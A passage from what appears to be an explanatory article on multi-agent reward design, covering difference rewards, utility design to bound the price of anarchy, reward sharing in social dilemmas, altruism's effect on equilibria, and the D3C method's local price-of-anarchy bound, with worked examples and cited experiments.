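Each move lengthens the driver's own trip but lowers that driver's designed loss by as much as it lowers total travel time. The first driver's designed loss of 140 minutes is 80 minutes of travel plus 60 minutes of delay to others, because this driver delays each of the other three by 10 minutes on each of two roads. The difference reward therefore works like a toll equivalent to 60 minutes.

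The proof holds for any default action, and for any other subtracted term that agent $i$ cannot influence. Garrido-Merchán compares the subtracted term to the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment from auction theory, in which each bidder pays for the loss their presence causes the others. Auctioneers must also get bidders to reveal their preferences honestly. Wolpert and Tumer point out that designers of artificial agents can skip this step because they write the agents' preferences themselves.

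### Why subtract anything

If the subtracted term is arbitrary, a designer could leave it out and give every agent $G$ as its reward. This reward is equally well aligned but hard to learn from. In a large group, the other agents' actions constantly change $G$, so an agent can hardly detect the effect of its own action. The subtracted term removes much of that noise.

Wolpert and Tumer measured the effect with 168 simulated agents that each chose one of seven nights to visit a bar every week. A night with $y$ visitors contributes $y e^{-y/6}$ to the group reward, a contribution that peaks at six visitors. The best arrangement puts six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh, for a total of about 13.2. Agents given the full group reward found this optimum after 6,500 weeks. Agents given the difference reward found it more than 30 times faster, although they needed to know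 only the attendance on their own night. When only one night had any value, agents given the difference reward were five times faster.

A third group of agents split each night's value equally among its visitors, and their total fell as they learned. A visitor's share is $e^{-y/6}$, which is larger on emptier nights, so these agents have a reason to spread out. But when they spread out evenly, with 24 agents on every night, the total is only about 3.1. Their rewards added up exactly to the group objective, but this did not ensure that an agent's gain was also the group's gain.

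The evidence from routing is weaker. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, simulated data networks in which adding a link can slow all traffic. In one network, the new link raised the average cost per packet from 72 to 87 when routers used the shortest path for their own packets, but only from 72 to 73 when they learned from an approximate difference reward. Across the experiments, the average cost was up to 32% higher with shortest-path routing than with the learners. However, a version of the rule with full knowledge of the network's load made some of the learners' decisions for them, and without this help the learners did no better than shortest-path routing on two of the four networks.

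### Potential games and local optima

The proof above shows that the designed game is a potential game, in which one shared function, here $G$, tracks every agent's gain from changing its own strategy.

In a potential game with finitely many joint choices, agents that change their actions one at a time, each to increase its own reward, must eventually reach a Nash equilibrium. Each change raises the shared function, so the agents can never return to an earlier joint choice and must run out of improvements. This can take a very long time, because finding an equilibrium is computationally hard in some of these games.

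The social optimum is always an equilibrium, since no agent can raise $G$ above its maximum, but there may be others. Suppose that two drones search for targets, and that the group earns a target's value once if at least one drone covers it. Drone 1 can cover target A, worth 10, or target B, worth 9. Drone 2 can cover A or target C, worth 1. If drone 1 is at A and drone 2 is at C, the group earns 11. Drone 1 would contribute only 9 at B, and drone 2 would contribute nothing at A, so neither moves. The group would earn 19 with drone 1 at B and drone 2 at A, but both drones would have to move, and the first move would lower the total. Under the difference reward, the drones can therefore settle at a local optimum, with a price of anarchy of $19/11$, or about 1.73.

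### Designing for the worst equilibrium

A designer can guard against such traps by choosing the rewards that minimise the price of anarchy. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden, 2018) shows how to do this when agents choose among resources such as targets. If $j$ agents use a resource of value $v$, the group gains $v\,w(j)$ and each of those agents receives a reward of $v f(j)$. The function $w$ is given, and the designer chooses $f$.

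Compare an equilibrium with the optimum. At each resource, let $a$ be the number of agents who use it only in the equilibrium, $b$ the number who use it only in the optimum, and $k$ the number who use it in both. Suppose that for all such numbers

$$w(b+k) - \mu\, w(a+k) + a f(a+k) - b f(a+k+1) \leq 0,$$

with $w(0) = f(0) = 0$. Multiply by each resource's value and add up over the resources. The first two terms become the optimal welfare minus $\mu$ times the equilibrium welfare. The last two become the total reward that the agents would lose if each, acting alone, switched to its part of the optimum. At an equilibrium this loss cannot be negative, so the optimal welfare is at most $\mu$ times the equilibrium welfare. Finding the $f$ with the smallest $\mu$ is a linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve quickly. Paccagnan and colleagues prove that the resulting bound is exact.

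For targets whose value counts once, $w(j) = 1$ for every $j \geq 1$, and one can find the best $\mu$ by hand. Three cases of the inequality suffice:

- $a = 0$, $b = 1$, $k = 0$ gives $f(1) \geq 1$.
- $a = j$, $b = 1$, $k = 0$ gives $f(j+1) \geq j f(j) - (\mu - 1)$.
- $a = j$, $b = 0$, $k = 0$ gives $j f(j) \leq \mu$.

Applying the second condition repeatedly, starting from the first, gives

$$f(j+1) \geq j!\left[1 - (\mu - 1)\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2!} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{j!}\right)\right].$$

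The sum in round brackets approaches $e - 1$. If $\mu - 1$ were smaller than $1/(e-1)$, the square bracket would stay above some positive number and $f$ would grow like $j!$, violating the third condition. The smallest possible $\mu$ is therefore $e/(e-1)$, or about 1.58. At a target of value 1, the rule that achieves this minimum gives a reward of 1 to a drone alone, about 0.42 each to two drones, about 0.25 each to three, and so on. Every equilibrium then achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the optimum.

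The difference reward and equal shares each guarantee only 50% of the optimal welfare. In the second part of *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, Paccagnan and Marden (2018) show that the difference reward corresponds to $f(j) = w(j) - w(j-1)$, which here gives a drone no reward for a target that another drone covers. Adding a second case shows that the two rules fail in opposite situations. In this case, each of ten drones can cover either a common target worth 10 or a private one worth 0.9.

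| Reward rule | Two drones, worst equilibrium | Ten drones, worst equilibrium | Guarantee for any such game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | 58% of optimum | 100% | 50% |
| Equal shares | 100% | 55% | 50% |
| Optimised rule | 100% | 70% | 63% |

With equal shares, all ten drones crowd onto the common target, because a tenth of 10 is more than 0.9. Under the optimised rule, seven do. With two drones, the optimised rule gives drone 2 a reward of about 4.2 for joining drone 1 at A, more than the 1 it gets at C. The move lowers the group's total from 11 to 10, but it cuts drone 1's reward so much that drone 1 leaves for B, and the total rises to 19. The drones don't get stuck at 11 because the rule no longer matches each agent's gain exactly to the group's gain. The drawback is that in the ten-drone case even the best equilibrium falls short of the optimum.

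The usual smoothness inequality does not show this improvement. It gives exact bounds only when the agents' rewards add up to the group's welfare, and equal shares are the best rule according to its bounds. Chandan and colleagues correct this by adding a term for the difference between total rewards and welfare. Their bounds also hold for coarse correlated equilibria, and therefore for agents with vanishing regret.

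### What the designer must know and pay

All these methods require a designer who knows the group objective and can evaluate it for situations that did not occur. This is harder when actions have later consequences, because the designer must calculate a difference reward by replacing everything the agent's action influences with defaults, and may misjudge what that includes. In another of Wolpert and Tumer's experiments, each "leader" had two followers who copied its choice of night. When the leaders' rewards ignored their followers, and the payoffs were chosen to exploit this omission, the leaders drove the group's reward to its minimum. Performance recovered after the program used past attendance to work out which agents moved together and corrected the rewards.

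The rewards also don't have to be budget balanced, meaning that they don't have to add up to the group's original total. At the four drivers' optimum, each driver has a designed loss of 75 minutes, for a total of 300, while their trips take a total of 260. If it takes two robots to lift a load worth 1, each has a difference reward of 1, so the rewards total 2. Among rules that base rewards on the number of users, only equal sharing always balances the budget. An imbalance costs nothing if the reward is just a number in a program, but people and firms would need real payments.

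Finally, the designer fixes the rule before learning starts. This can be an advantage, since the optimised rule for targets works for any number of drones and any set of targets. But a fixed rule can become outdated. A constant toll of half an hour is right for Pigou's original example. If roadworks lengthen the trip on the wide road to an hour and a half, this toll sends everyone onto the narrow road, although a quarter of drivers should take the wide one. A toll that always equals $x$ would adjust correctly, but only because its formula still describes the delay each driver causes the others.

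Gemp and colleagues object to central coordination on similar grounds. A coordinator has to ask every agent about its preferences, and ask again whenever those preferences change. The number of possible interactions grows exponentially with the number of agents, and if the coordinator fails, the whole system fails.

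## Sharing a fixed part of the reward

Agents can also change their incentives without a central designer. Before play starts, they agree that each will give the others a fixed share of whatever it earns, so each has a reason to care how the others do. The agreement can be a single number, the share that an agent keeps. It is budget balanced because the agents only redistribute existing rewards, but it assumes that they value rewards in the same units and cannot back out later.

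### A prisoner's dilemma with sharing

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, call this arrangement reward exchange. Each of $n$ agents keeps a share $s$ of its reward $r_i$ and divides the rest equally among the others, so agent $i$ ends up with

$$r_i' = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma for two agents. An agent that defects earns 1 for itself, and an agent that cooperates earns 3 for the other. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the cooperator gets nothing. Without sharing, defection is dominant, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other agent does.

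Suppose that each agent keeps a share $s$ of its reward and gives the rest to the other agent. An agent that cooperates gives up a reward of 1, of which it would have kept $s$. The other agent gains 3, and the cooperator receives $3(1-s)$ of that. Cooperation is therefore better when $3(1-s) > s$, or $s < 3/4$.

| Choices | Agent's reward without sharing | Each keeps 3/4 | Each keeps 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
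| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only this agent defects | 4 | 3 | 2.8 |
| Only the other agent defects | 0 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each agent is indifferent between its two actions when both keep exactly 3/4 of their reward, and cooperation becomes dominant when both keep slightly less. The agreement then doesn't reduce the agents' rewards, because two cooperators give each other equal amounts and still end up with 3 each.

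### How much an agent can keep

Willis and colleagues define a social dilemma by three conditions. First, an agent that cooperates raises the total reward, whatever the others do. Second, each agent would earn more by defecting for at least some choices by the others. Third, every agent prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The symmetrical self-interest level, $s^*$, is the largest share of their own rewards that all agents can keep while sharing the rest still makes cooperation dominant. In the example it is 3/4. The higher the level, the less agents need to share.

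The level is at least $1/n$. If every agent keeps $1/n$ of its reward and gives $1/n$ to each of the others, they all receive the average reward, so each agent gains exactly when the total rises. By the first condition, cooperation always raises the total.

Larger groups usually have to share more. Suppose that $n$ agents play a version of the dilemma in which a cooperator's gift of 3 is split equally among the other $n-1$ agents. A cooperator gets back a share $(1-s)/(n-1)$ of that gift, so cooperation is dominant when

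$$\frac{3(1-s)}{n-1} > s, \qquad \text{or} \qquad s < \frac{3}{n+2}.$$

Three agents can keep up to 3/5 of their rewards, ten can keep a quarter, and a hundred can keep only about 3%.

In some games, agents can keep more of their reward and still gain from cooperating if they choose who receives the rest. Suppose that the agents stand in a circle and each cooperator gives the whole benefit of 3 to the next agent. Under equal sharing, most of what an agent gives away goes to agents who did nothing for it. If each agent instead gives more than a quarter of its reward to the one agent whose cooperation benefits it, every agent gains by cooperating, however large the circle is.

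A mixing matrix can describe any such arrangement. Its entry $A_{ij}$ is the share of agent $i$'s reward that goes to agent $j$, so each row sums to 1 and the diagonal entries are the shares that agents keep. The general self-interest level is the highest value the smallest diagonal entry can take while cooperation is still dominant for everyone. For three agents, it is 3/4 in the circle but only 3/5 when each cooperator benefits both others equally, because each agent then has two others to reward.

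Finding the best matrix means solving a linear program with one inequality for each agent and each combination of the others' choices, or $n2^{n-1}$ in total. Willis and colleagues solved a game with 17 agents in 86 seconds on a laptop, but the time roughly tripled with each additional agent. Writing down a game with 30 agents would take about 30 billion numbers.

### The selfishness level

*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2014) defines an older measure with a weaker requirement. It adds a multiple of social welfare $W$ to every agent's reward, so that agent $i$ receives $r_i + \gamma W$. The selfishness level is the smallest $\gamma$ for which some Nash equilibrium without randomization is a social optimum. Here, a low value indicates an easy game.

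The calculation usually requires only one division. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that abandons mutual cooperation gains 1 and lowers the total from 6 to 4, so $\gamma$ must be at least 1/2 to deter it. Apt and Schäfer call this ratio of private gain to public loss the appeal factor of a deviation. If a game has only one optimum, its selfishness level is the largest appeal factor among the profitable deviations from that optimum.

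The same method works for the four drivers with the shortcut. At the optimum, a driver who switches to the shortcut saves 15 minutes and raises the total by 5, so the selfishness level is 3.

The added reward $\gamma W$ seems to come from nowhere, but dividing everything by $1 + n\gamma$ restores the original total without changing anyone's preferences. The result is reward exchange in which each agent keeps

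$$s = \frac{1+\gamma}{1+n\gamma}.$$

For the prisoner's dilemma this gives 3/4 again. For the drivers it gives 4/13, so each driver would bear about 31% of their own travel time and 23% of every other driver's.

The two measures do not always agree, because making the optimum an equilibrium is easier than making it dominant. Suppose that mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma gives each agent 1.5 instead of 1. The selfishness level is still 1/2, which corresponds to each agent keeping 3/4 of its reward, because the calculation involves only deviations from mutual cooperation. But if each agent keeps 0.7, an agent facing a defector gets 1.2 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Mutual defection stops being an equilibrium only when each agent keeps less than 5/8.

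This change also lowers the price of anarchy, from $6/2 = 3$ to $6/3 = 2$, so the game with the smaller loss from selfishness needs more sharing. Apt and Schäfer prove that the selfishness level and the price of anarchy have no general relation. For any positive selfishness level and any price of anarchy above 1, some game has both. They also point out that adding a constant to every reward changes the price of anarchy but not the selfishness level.

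Equal sharing cannot always make the best actions for the group dominant. Willis and colleagues describe three agents who do best as a group when exactly two of them cooperate. If each keeps 3/5 of its reward, the defector gets 3 and each cooperator gets 2, so all three would prefer to be the defector. Because equal sharing treats the agents alike, it cannot determine which one defects. The agents can agree on a defector in advance and choose an unequal mixing matrix that makes each agent's role dominant, but then some of them can keep only 3/11 of their rewards.

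### Tests with learning agents

These calculations need a table of payoffs, which does not exist for a Markov game with thousands of steps. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) instead estimated the level by training agents in three environments from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent tests. The agents learned separately with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

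In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples worth a reward of 1 each. Apples grow back faster when more are left in the patch, and an empty patch never recovers. In Clean Up, seven agents also pick apples, but the apples grow only if an agent spends time cleaning a river, which earns no reward.

Training began with one agent and no sharing, and the researchers added the others gradually. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four managed the apples well in all five runs, each with a different random seed. Groups of five to seven stripped the patches bare. With more agents, each one bears less of the future loss caused by picking an apple.

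The researchers then introduced sharing and increased it in stages, with 9,000 episodes of 2,000 steps at each stage. They started from selfish behavior because if agents can leave a selfish equilibrium once sharing begins, they will probably end up cooperating from other starting points too.

| Share kept | Commons Harvest, mean total reward | Clean Up, mean total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
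| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |

The estimated self-interest level is the largest share of its own reward each agent can keep with the total reward not statistically worse than the best total measured. It is at least 0.29 and below 0.33 in Commons Harvest, and at least 0.25 and below 0.29 in Clean Up. In both games, this is about twice the 0.14 that each of seven agents would keep if they split everything equally.

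The result for Commons Harvest is clear, since the total nearly doubles between shares of 0.33 and 0.29. The Clean Up result depends on the statistical threshold. The test for a share of 0.29 gave a p-value of 0.06, and the researchers counted a share as worse if its p-value was below 0.1. With the usual threshold of 0.05, the estimate would have been the same as for Commons Harvest.

The best total measured may also be well below the true optimum. In Commons Harvest, seven sharing agents collected less in total than one agent alone. With equal shares, they would all have earned more if six had stood in a corner while the seventh picked apples. The experiments therefore show only how much sharing these learners need to reach the best total they can achieve with sharing.

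Each stage continued from the previous one, so agents at lower values of $s$ had also trained for longer. A separate set of runs makes it unlikely that this extra training explains the improvement. Agents in these runs had previously trained only alone. They did not learn to cooperate without sharing, but they did at the estimated level, where they earned slightly more than agents that split everything equally. Agents that kept slightly more of their own reward than the estimated level also learned to cooperate, but more slowly. How much sharing a group needs therefore depends partly on whether its agents have already learned to act selfishly.

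Sharing did not help in the third environment, Externality Mushrooms, where the total reward fell slightly as sharing increased. Five agents eat red mushrooms, which reward only the eater, or other kinds that reward the group. When Willis and colleagues mixed cooperative and selfish policies in different proportions, the total was highest with one selfish agent, so the game does not meet their definition of a social dilemma. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same color grow, and a purely selfish agent generally does better by eating the green ones, which reward everyone. PPO agents that started in the full group did not learn this because the benefit comes many steps later. Sharing rewards cannot fix this failure to learn, even though the poor result looked like a conflict of interests.

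### Sharing is a form of altruism

An agent that receives part of the others' rewards behaves like one that cares about them. Dividing the formula for reward exchange by $s$ gives

$$\frac{r_i'}{s} = r_i + \alpha \sum_{j\neq i} r_j, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1-s}{(n-1)s}.$$

Dividing an agent's reward by a positive constant doesn't change its choices. In a group of $n$, an agent that keeps a share $s$ of its reward therefore acts exactly like an altruist that values a unit of anyone else's reward at $\alpha$ units of its own. If agents keep everything, $\alpha = 0$. If they keep $1/n$, $\alpha = 1$ and they value everyone's reward equally.

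On this scale, the prisoner's dilemma requires an altruism of 1/3, and so does the larger version in which a cooperator's gift is split among all the others, with any number of agents. As agents are added to that game, the share of its reward that each can keep falls only because it must divide the rest among more of them. The estimates from Melting Pot correspond to an altruism between 1/3 and 0.4 in Commons Harvest and between 0.4 and 0.5 in Clean Up.

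Solving the formula for $s$ gives $s = 1/(1 + (n-1)\alpha)$. To reach an altruism of 1/2, each agent can keep a quarter of its reward in a group of seven, but only 0.2% in a group of a thousand.

### Altruism can weaken the guarantee

The equivalence matters because computer scientists have found that altruism often worsens the price of anarchy. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, give each agent the loss $(1-\alpha)f_i + \alpha F$, where $F$ is the total loss. This equals $f_i$ plus $\alpha$ times everyone else's loss, so it is the same as sharing. They still judge the outcome by the original total loss.

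In congestion games with linear delays, such as the four-driver network, the worst possible ratio is

$$\frac{5+4\alpha}{2+\alpha}.$$

The bound on the price of anarchy rises from 5/2 for selfish agents to 3 for full altruists. Caragiannis and colleagues found this bound for equilibria without randomization. Chen and colleagues extended it to coarse correlated equilibria, and therefore to agents with vanishing regret, as long as regret is measured in shared losses.

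The proof adapts the smoothness argument. Consider a resource whose delay equals its number of users, with $z$ users in the equilibrium and $y$ in the optimum. When agents switch one at a time to their parts of the optimum, each of the $y$ that arrive has a delay of at most $z+1$ and adds 1 to the delay of each of the $z$ agents already there. An altruist counts this harm at weight $\alpha$. Each of the $z$ agents that leave relieves $z-1$ others, which also counts at weight $\alpha$. The proof therefore needs the inequality

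$$y\big((1+\alpha)z+1\big) - \alpha z(z-1) \;\leq\; \frac{5+4\alpha}{3}\,y^2 + \frac{1-\alpha}{3}\,z^2,$$

which holds for all whole numbers $y, z \geq 0$. The game is then smooth in the adapted sense, with $\lambda = (5+4\alpha)/3$ and $\mu = (1-\alpha)/3$, and $\lambda/(1-\mu)$ is the bound above. With $\alpha = 0$, these are the values 5/3 and 1/3 for selfish agents.

The bound is exact. For full altruists, a variation on the earlier example with three agents and six resources reaches it. Each agent still chooses between a short option (one A resource and one B) and a long one (one A and two Bs), but each user of a B resource now has a cost of 2 instead of 1 for every agent on it.

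If all three agents take the short option, each loses $1 + 2 = 3$, for a total of 9. If all take the long option, each has its A to itself and shares both Bs with one other agent, so it loses $1 + 4 + 4 = 9$, for a total of 27. If only one agent then switches to its short option, it loses 8 instead of 9, but the other two together lose 1 more, so the total stays at 27. Full altruists therefore gain nothing by switching alone and can stay at three times the optimum.

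Selfish agents would do much better here. The switch lowers the agent's own cost by 1, and the short option is better for a selfish agent whatever the others do, so without sharing the three agents always reach the optimum. The problem remains without the exact tie. If a B resource costs 1.9 per agent instead of 2, the switch raises the total cost, so full altruists stay stuck at almost three times the optimum.

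When agents split the cost of what they use, the worst case gets worse as they become more altruistic. Chen and colleagues prove that the ratio in such games can reach $n/(1-\alpha)$. In the earlier example, ten selfish users could get stuck on a link that costs 10 instead of 1. With an altruism of 1/2, they can get stuck on a link that costs 20. Each pays 2 and could switch to the cheap link for 1, but the group would then have to pay for both links. Full altruists would not switch alone however much the expensive link cost, so the ratio has no upper limit.

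In other games, altruism leaves the guarantee unchanged or improves it. The internet providers in Blum and colleagues' example are guaranteed at least half the best possible welfare at every level of altruism. When each agent picks one of several parallel links with linear delays, the worst ratio of total delay to the optimum is $4/(3+\alpha)$, which falls from 4/3 to 1 as $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1. This bound holds only if no agent randomizes. When the links are identical, agents who each pick one at random are in equilibrium at any level of altruism. With many agents and equally many links, their expected total delay is close to twice the optimum.

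Altruism also helps when there are so many users that no single one noticeably affects the traffic. *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2014) shows that the ratio for linear delays is then at most $4/(3+2\alpha-\alpha^2)$, which again falls from 4/3 to 1 as $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1. On Pigou's roads, commuters with an altruism of 1/2 count their own delay and half the delay they cause. They stop joining the narrow road when two thirds of them are on it, and the average trip takes under 47 minutes, compared with 60 for selfish commuters and 45 at the optimum. But to reach this level of altruism by sharing, users in such a large group would have to give away almost all of their own rewards.

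### Why both results hold

Sharing can make cooperation dominant in every social dilemma, but it can also raise the price of anarchy. These findings do not conflict because they depend on different assumptions and concern different equilibria.

The result about dilemmas assumes that an agent's cooperation raises the total whatever the others do. The game with six resources violates this assumption. An agent that takes its short option helps the group if the others do the same, but not if both others take the long option. In the latter case, an agent that cares only about the total has no reason to be the first to switch to the short option.

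More generally, sharing makes the optimum more attractive. Full altruists never leave it, since no change can improve the total. Chen and colleagues prove that in linear congestion games the price of stability, which measures the best equilibrium, is at most $2/(1+\alpha)$. This bound falls from 2 to 1 as altruism grows. The price of anarchy depends on the worst equilibrium, and altruism can add bad equilibria as well as good ones. Chen and colleagues explain that an altruist also considers the many agents its move would affect, and therefore accepts more situations as stable. The two drones in the previous section were stuck for the same reason.

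Sharing can also help in a particular game even when it raises the worst case for the whole family. The four-driver network belongs to the family for which the bound rises from 5/2 to 3, but sharing can reduce these drivers' total travel time. When each keeps more than 2/3 of their own travel time, all four stay on the shortcut and the total is 320 minutes. When they keep between 4/13 and 2/3, two of them leave it, one for each original route, and the total falls to 270. Below 4/13, all of them leave and the total is 260, the optimum. Apart from ties at the two thresholds, these are the only equilibria in which every driver sticks to one route.

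A group that wants to fix its share in advance therefore has to know its game well. Keeping half would give the drivers most of the possible improvement, but it would change nothing for ten agents in the larger prisoner's dilemma, who can keep at most a quarter. In the game with six resources, sharing is unnecessary, and equal shares stabilize an outcome that selfish agents would leave. With the D3C method, agents don't need to choose a share beforehand because they learn their mixing weights during play.

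## Estimating the price of anarchy during learning

D3C stands for "decentralized, differentiable, dynamic compromise". Agents that use it begin by learning almost entirely from their own losses, then adjust their mixing weights to lower an estimate of the price of anarchy. They cannot compute the ratio itself while they learn, so Gemp and colleagues derive an estimate that each agent can work out from the growth of its own loss over a single learning step.

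### Mixing losses

The mixing matrix $A$ works for losses as it does for rewards: row $i$ gives the non-negative shares, summing to 1, in which agent $i$ divides its loss. Agent $i$ then learns from the mixed loss

$$f_i^A(x) = \sum_j A_{ji} f_j(x),$$

which adds up what it keeps of its own loss and what the others pass to it. These weights are in column $i$, which need not sum to 1.

Suppose that three agents have losses of 10, 20 and 30 and that

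$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.05 & 0.05 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 & 0.1 \\ 0.5 & 0.2 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Agent 1 keeps 90% of its own loss and bears 30% of agent 2's and half of agent 3's, so its mixed loss is $9 + 6 + 15 = 30$. The other two have mixed losses of 18.5 and 11.5. The total is still 60, and it stays the same for any matrix whose rows sum to 1:

$$\sum_i f_i^A(x) = \sum_j \Big(\sum_i A_{ji}\Big) f_j(x) = \sum_j f_j(x).$$

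Mixing is therefore budget balanced. It also doesn't change the lowest possible total loss, which is the denominator of the price of anarchy. It can change only which joint choices are equilibria, so a mixture that lowers the ratio must lower the total loss at the worst equilibrium.

### Why agents cannot compute the ratio itself

Computing the price of anarchy requires both the social optimum and the worst equilibrium, and each can be very hard to find. *Dynamic network congestion games* (2020) shows that finding the lowest total loss in traffic games where timing matters is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast algorithm that solves every case.

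Equilibria are no easier to analyze. *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) turns any logical formula into a two-player game. The game always has an equilibrium in which both players choose a safe action and get nothing. It has better equilibria, in which each player gets 1, only if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the formula true. Deciding whether a good equilibrium exists is therefore NP-hard.

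That result concerns the best equilibrium, but changing one payoff extends it to the worst. Suppose both players get 10 instead of 0 when both choose the safe action. The equilibria stay the same, and the safe one is now the optimum, with a total payoff of 20. Any other equilibrium has a total payoff of 2. The price of anarchy is then 10 if the formula can be true and 1 if it cannot, so even deciding whether it is above 1 is NP-hard.

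Requiring less of the agents does not necessarily make a solution easier to find. According to *Avoiding the Worst* (2026), finding a joint action in which no agent has chosen its worst response to the others can be as hard as finding an equilibrium without randomization.

Smoothness also provides a useful upper bound on the ratio. But Anagnostides and Sandholm (2023) explain in *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria* that finding the best such bound means solving a linear program built from the smoothness constraints. There is one constraint for every joint choice of actions, so a game with 20 agents and ten actions each would have $10^{20}$ constraints.

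A learner also lacks the necessary information, because it sees losses only for the strategies that it and the others have tried. For agents that learn by gradient descent, these strategies form a single path through a huge space.

### A ratio for one learning step

Gemp and colleagues therefore shrink the game until it fits on that path. At any moment, the agents have a joint strategy $x$ and are about to take a gradient step to a new one. The local price of anarchy is the ratio for a game in which they can move only along the short line between the two:

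$$\rho_x(f^A, \Delta t) = \frac{\max_{x^* \in X_\tau^*} \sum_i f_i^A(x^*)}{\min_{\tau \in [0, \Delta t]} \sum_i f_i^A\big(x - \tau F(x)\big)} \geq 1.$$

Here $F(x)$ contains the slope of each agent's mixed loss with respect to its own strategy, and $\Delta t$ is the size of the learning step. $\tau$ measures how far along the line the agents have moved, from $0$ at $x$ to $\Delta t$ at the end of the step. $X_\tau^*$ is the set of equilibria of the restricted game. All losses must be positive.

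Another of Gemp and colleagues' games shows the difference in scale between the two ratios. Two agents each choose a number between 0 and 1, which one can think of as an effort that is costly to the agent and protects the other. With one parameter set to 0.1, agent 1's loss is

$$f_1(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 + \frac{1}{x_2^2 + 0.1},$$

and agent 2's is the same with the roles reversed. Lower effort always reduces an agent's own loss, so the only equilibrium is zero effort, where each loses 10. At the optimum, each makes an effort of about 0.95 and loses 1.9. The price of anarchy is about 5.3.

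Suppose both agents are at 0.5, keep their own losses, and take a step of size 0.01. The slope of $x_1^2$ at 0.5 is 1, so each agent lowers its effort to 0.49. Each agent's loss rises from 3.107 to 3.180, so the local price of anarchy is $3.180/3.107$, or about 1.024. Computing this ratio requires no information about zero effort or the optimum.

### The upper bound

The local ratio still involves everyone's losses. Gemp and colleagues' main theorem bounds it by the largest of $n$ numbers, one for each agent:

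$$\rho_x(f^A, \Delta t) \leq \max_i \left\{ 1 + \Delta t\, \text{ReLU}\!\left( \frac{d}{dt}\log f_i^A(x) + \frac{\|\nabla_{x_i} f_i^A(x)\|^2}{\bar\mu\, f_i^A(x)} \right) \right\}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the bound is never below 1. The expression $\frac{d}{dt}\log f_i^A(x)$ is the relative growth rate of agent $i$'s mixed loss while all the agents learn. If a loss of 50 is growing at a rate of 5, the relative rate is 0.1. In the fraction, $\nabla_{x_i} f_i^A(x)$ is the gradient that agent $i$ follows, $\|\cdot\|$ is the length of a vector, and $\bar\mu$ is a positive number that the user chooses.

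An agent's loss can grow even though the agent always steps downhill, because the others are moving too:

$$\frac{d}{dt} f_i^A = -\|\nabla_{x_i} f_i^A\|^2 - \sum_{j \neq i} \big\langle \nabla_{x_j} f_i^A,\, \nabla_{x_j} f_j^A \big\rangle.$$

The squared slope is agent $i$'s own progress. The sum is the effect of the other agents' steps, and each term in angle brackets is large and negative when the best direction for agent $j$ is bad for agent $i$. In the effort game, an agent's own step lowers its loss at a rate of 1, while the other agent's step raises it at a rate of about 8.16. The loss therefore grows at a rate of 7.16, which is 2.31 times the loss itself.

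This formula also helps to interpret $\bar\mu$. If $\bar\mu = 1$, the fraction in the bound cancels the agent's own progress, and only the effect of the others remains. As $\bar\mu$ grows, the fraction shrinks to zero and the bound counts the agent's own progress in full.

The theorem assumes that the slopes change gradually, meaning that the change in agent $i$'s slope between two points is at most a constant $\beta_i$ times the distance between them. It also holds only "to $O(\Delta t^2)$", so the bound can be off by an amount roughly proportional to the square of the step size. This qualification is necessary in the effort game, where a very large $\bar\mu$ gives a bound of $1 + 0.01 \times 2.305 = 1.0231$, slightly below the true local ratio of 1.0236. Halving the step cuts the discrepancy to a quarter, from about 0.0005 to 0.00013.

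### The proof

The proof starts from the smoothness inequality that Roughgarden used to bound the ordinary price of anarchy and applies it to the two ends of the line. Let $x'$ be the joint strategy after the step. Let $b_i = f_i^A(x)$ be agent $i$'s mixed loss before the step and $c_i = f_i^A(x')$ its mixed loss afterwards.

Suppose that after the step agent $i$ alone went back to its old strategy. It would be undoing a downhill move, so its loss should rise. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its slope there, shows that the loss would rise by at least

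$$a_i = \Delta t\, \|\nabla_{x_i} f_i^A(x)\|^2 - (\text{terms in } \Delta t^2 \text{ and } \Delta t^3).$$

The limit on how fast slopes change bounds the subtracted terms, so $a_i$ is not negative when the step is short enough. In the effort game, if one agent alone went back to 0.5, it would lose 3.190 instead of 3.180. The increase of about 0.0099 is close to $0.01 \times 1^2$, the estimate from the slope alone.

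The smoothness inequality, with $x$ as the alternative to $x'$, limits the sum of the losses that agents would have if each went back alone. That sum is at least $\sum_i (c_i + a_i)$, so

$$\sum_i a_i \;\leq\; \lambda \sum_i b_i - (1-\mu)\sum_i c_i. \qquad (*)$$

Gemp and colleagues next split this condition by agent. Each agent looks for its own parameters $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_i$ with

$$a_i \leq \lambda_i b_i - (1-\mu_i)c_i.$$

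If every agent succeeds, the largest $\lambda_i$ and the largest $\mu_i$ satisfy $(*)$ for the whole group.

Each agent then makes its own ratio $\lambda_i/(1-\mu_i)$ as small as possible. With $m_i = 1 - \mu_i$, the problem is

$$\text{minimize } \frac{\lambda_i}{m_i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lambda_i b_i \geq a_i + m_i c_i, \quad \lambda_i \geq m_i, \quad 0 < m_i \leq \bar\mu.$$

Dividing the condition on $\lambda_i b_i$ by $m_i b_i$ gives

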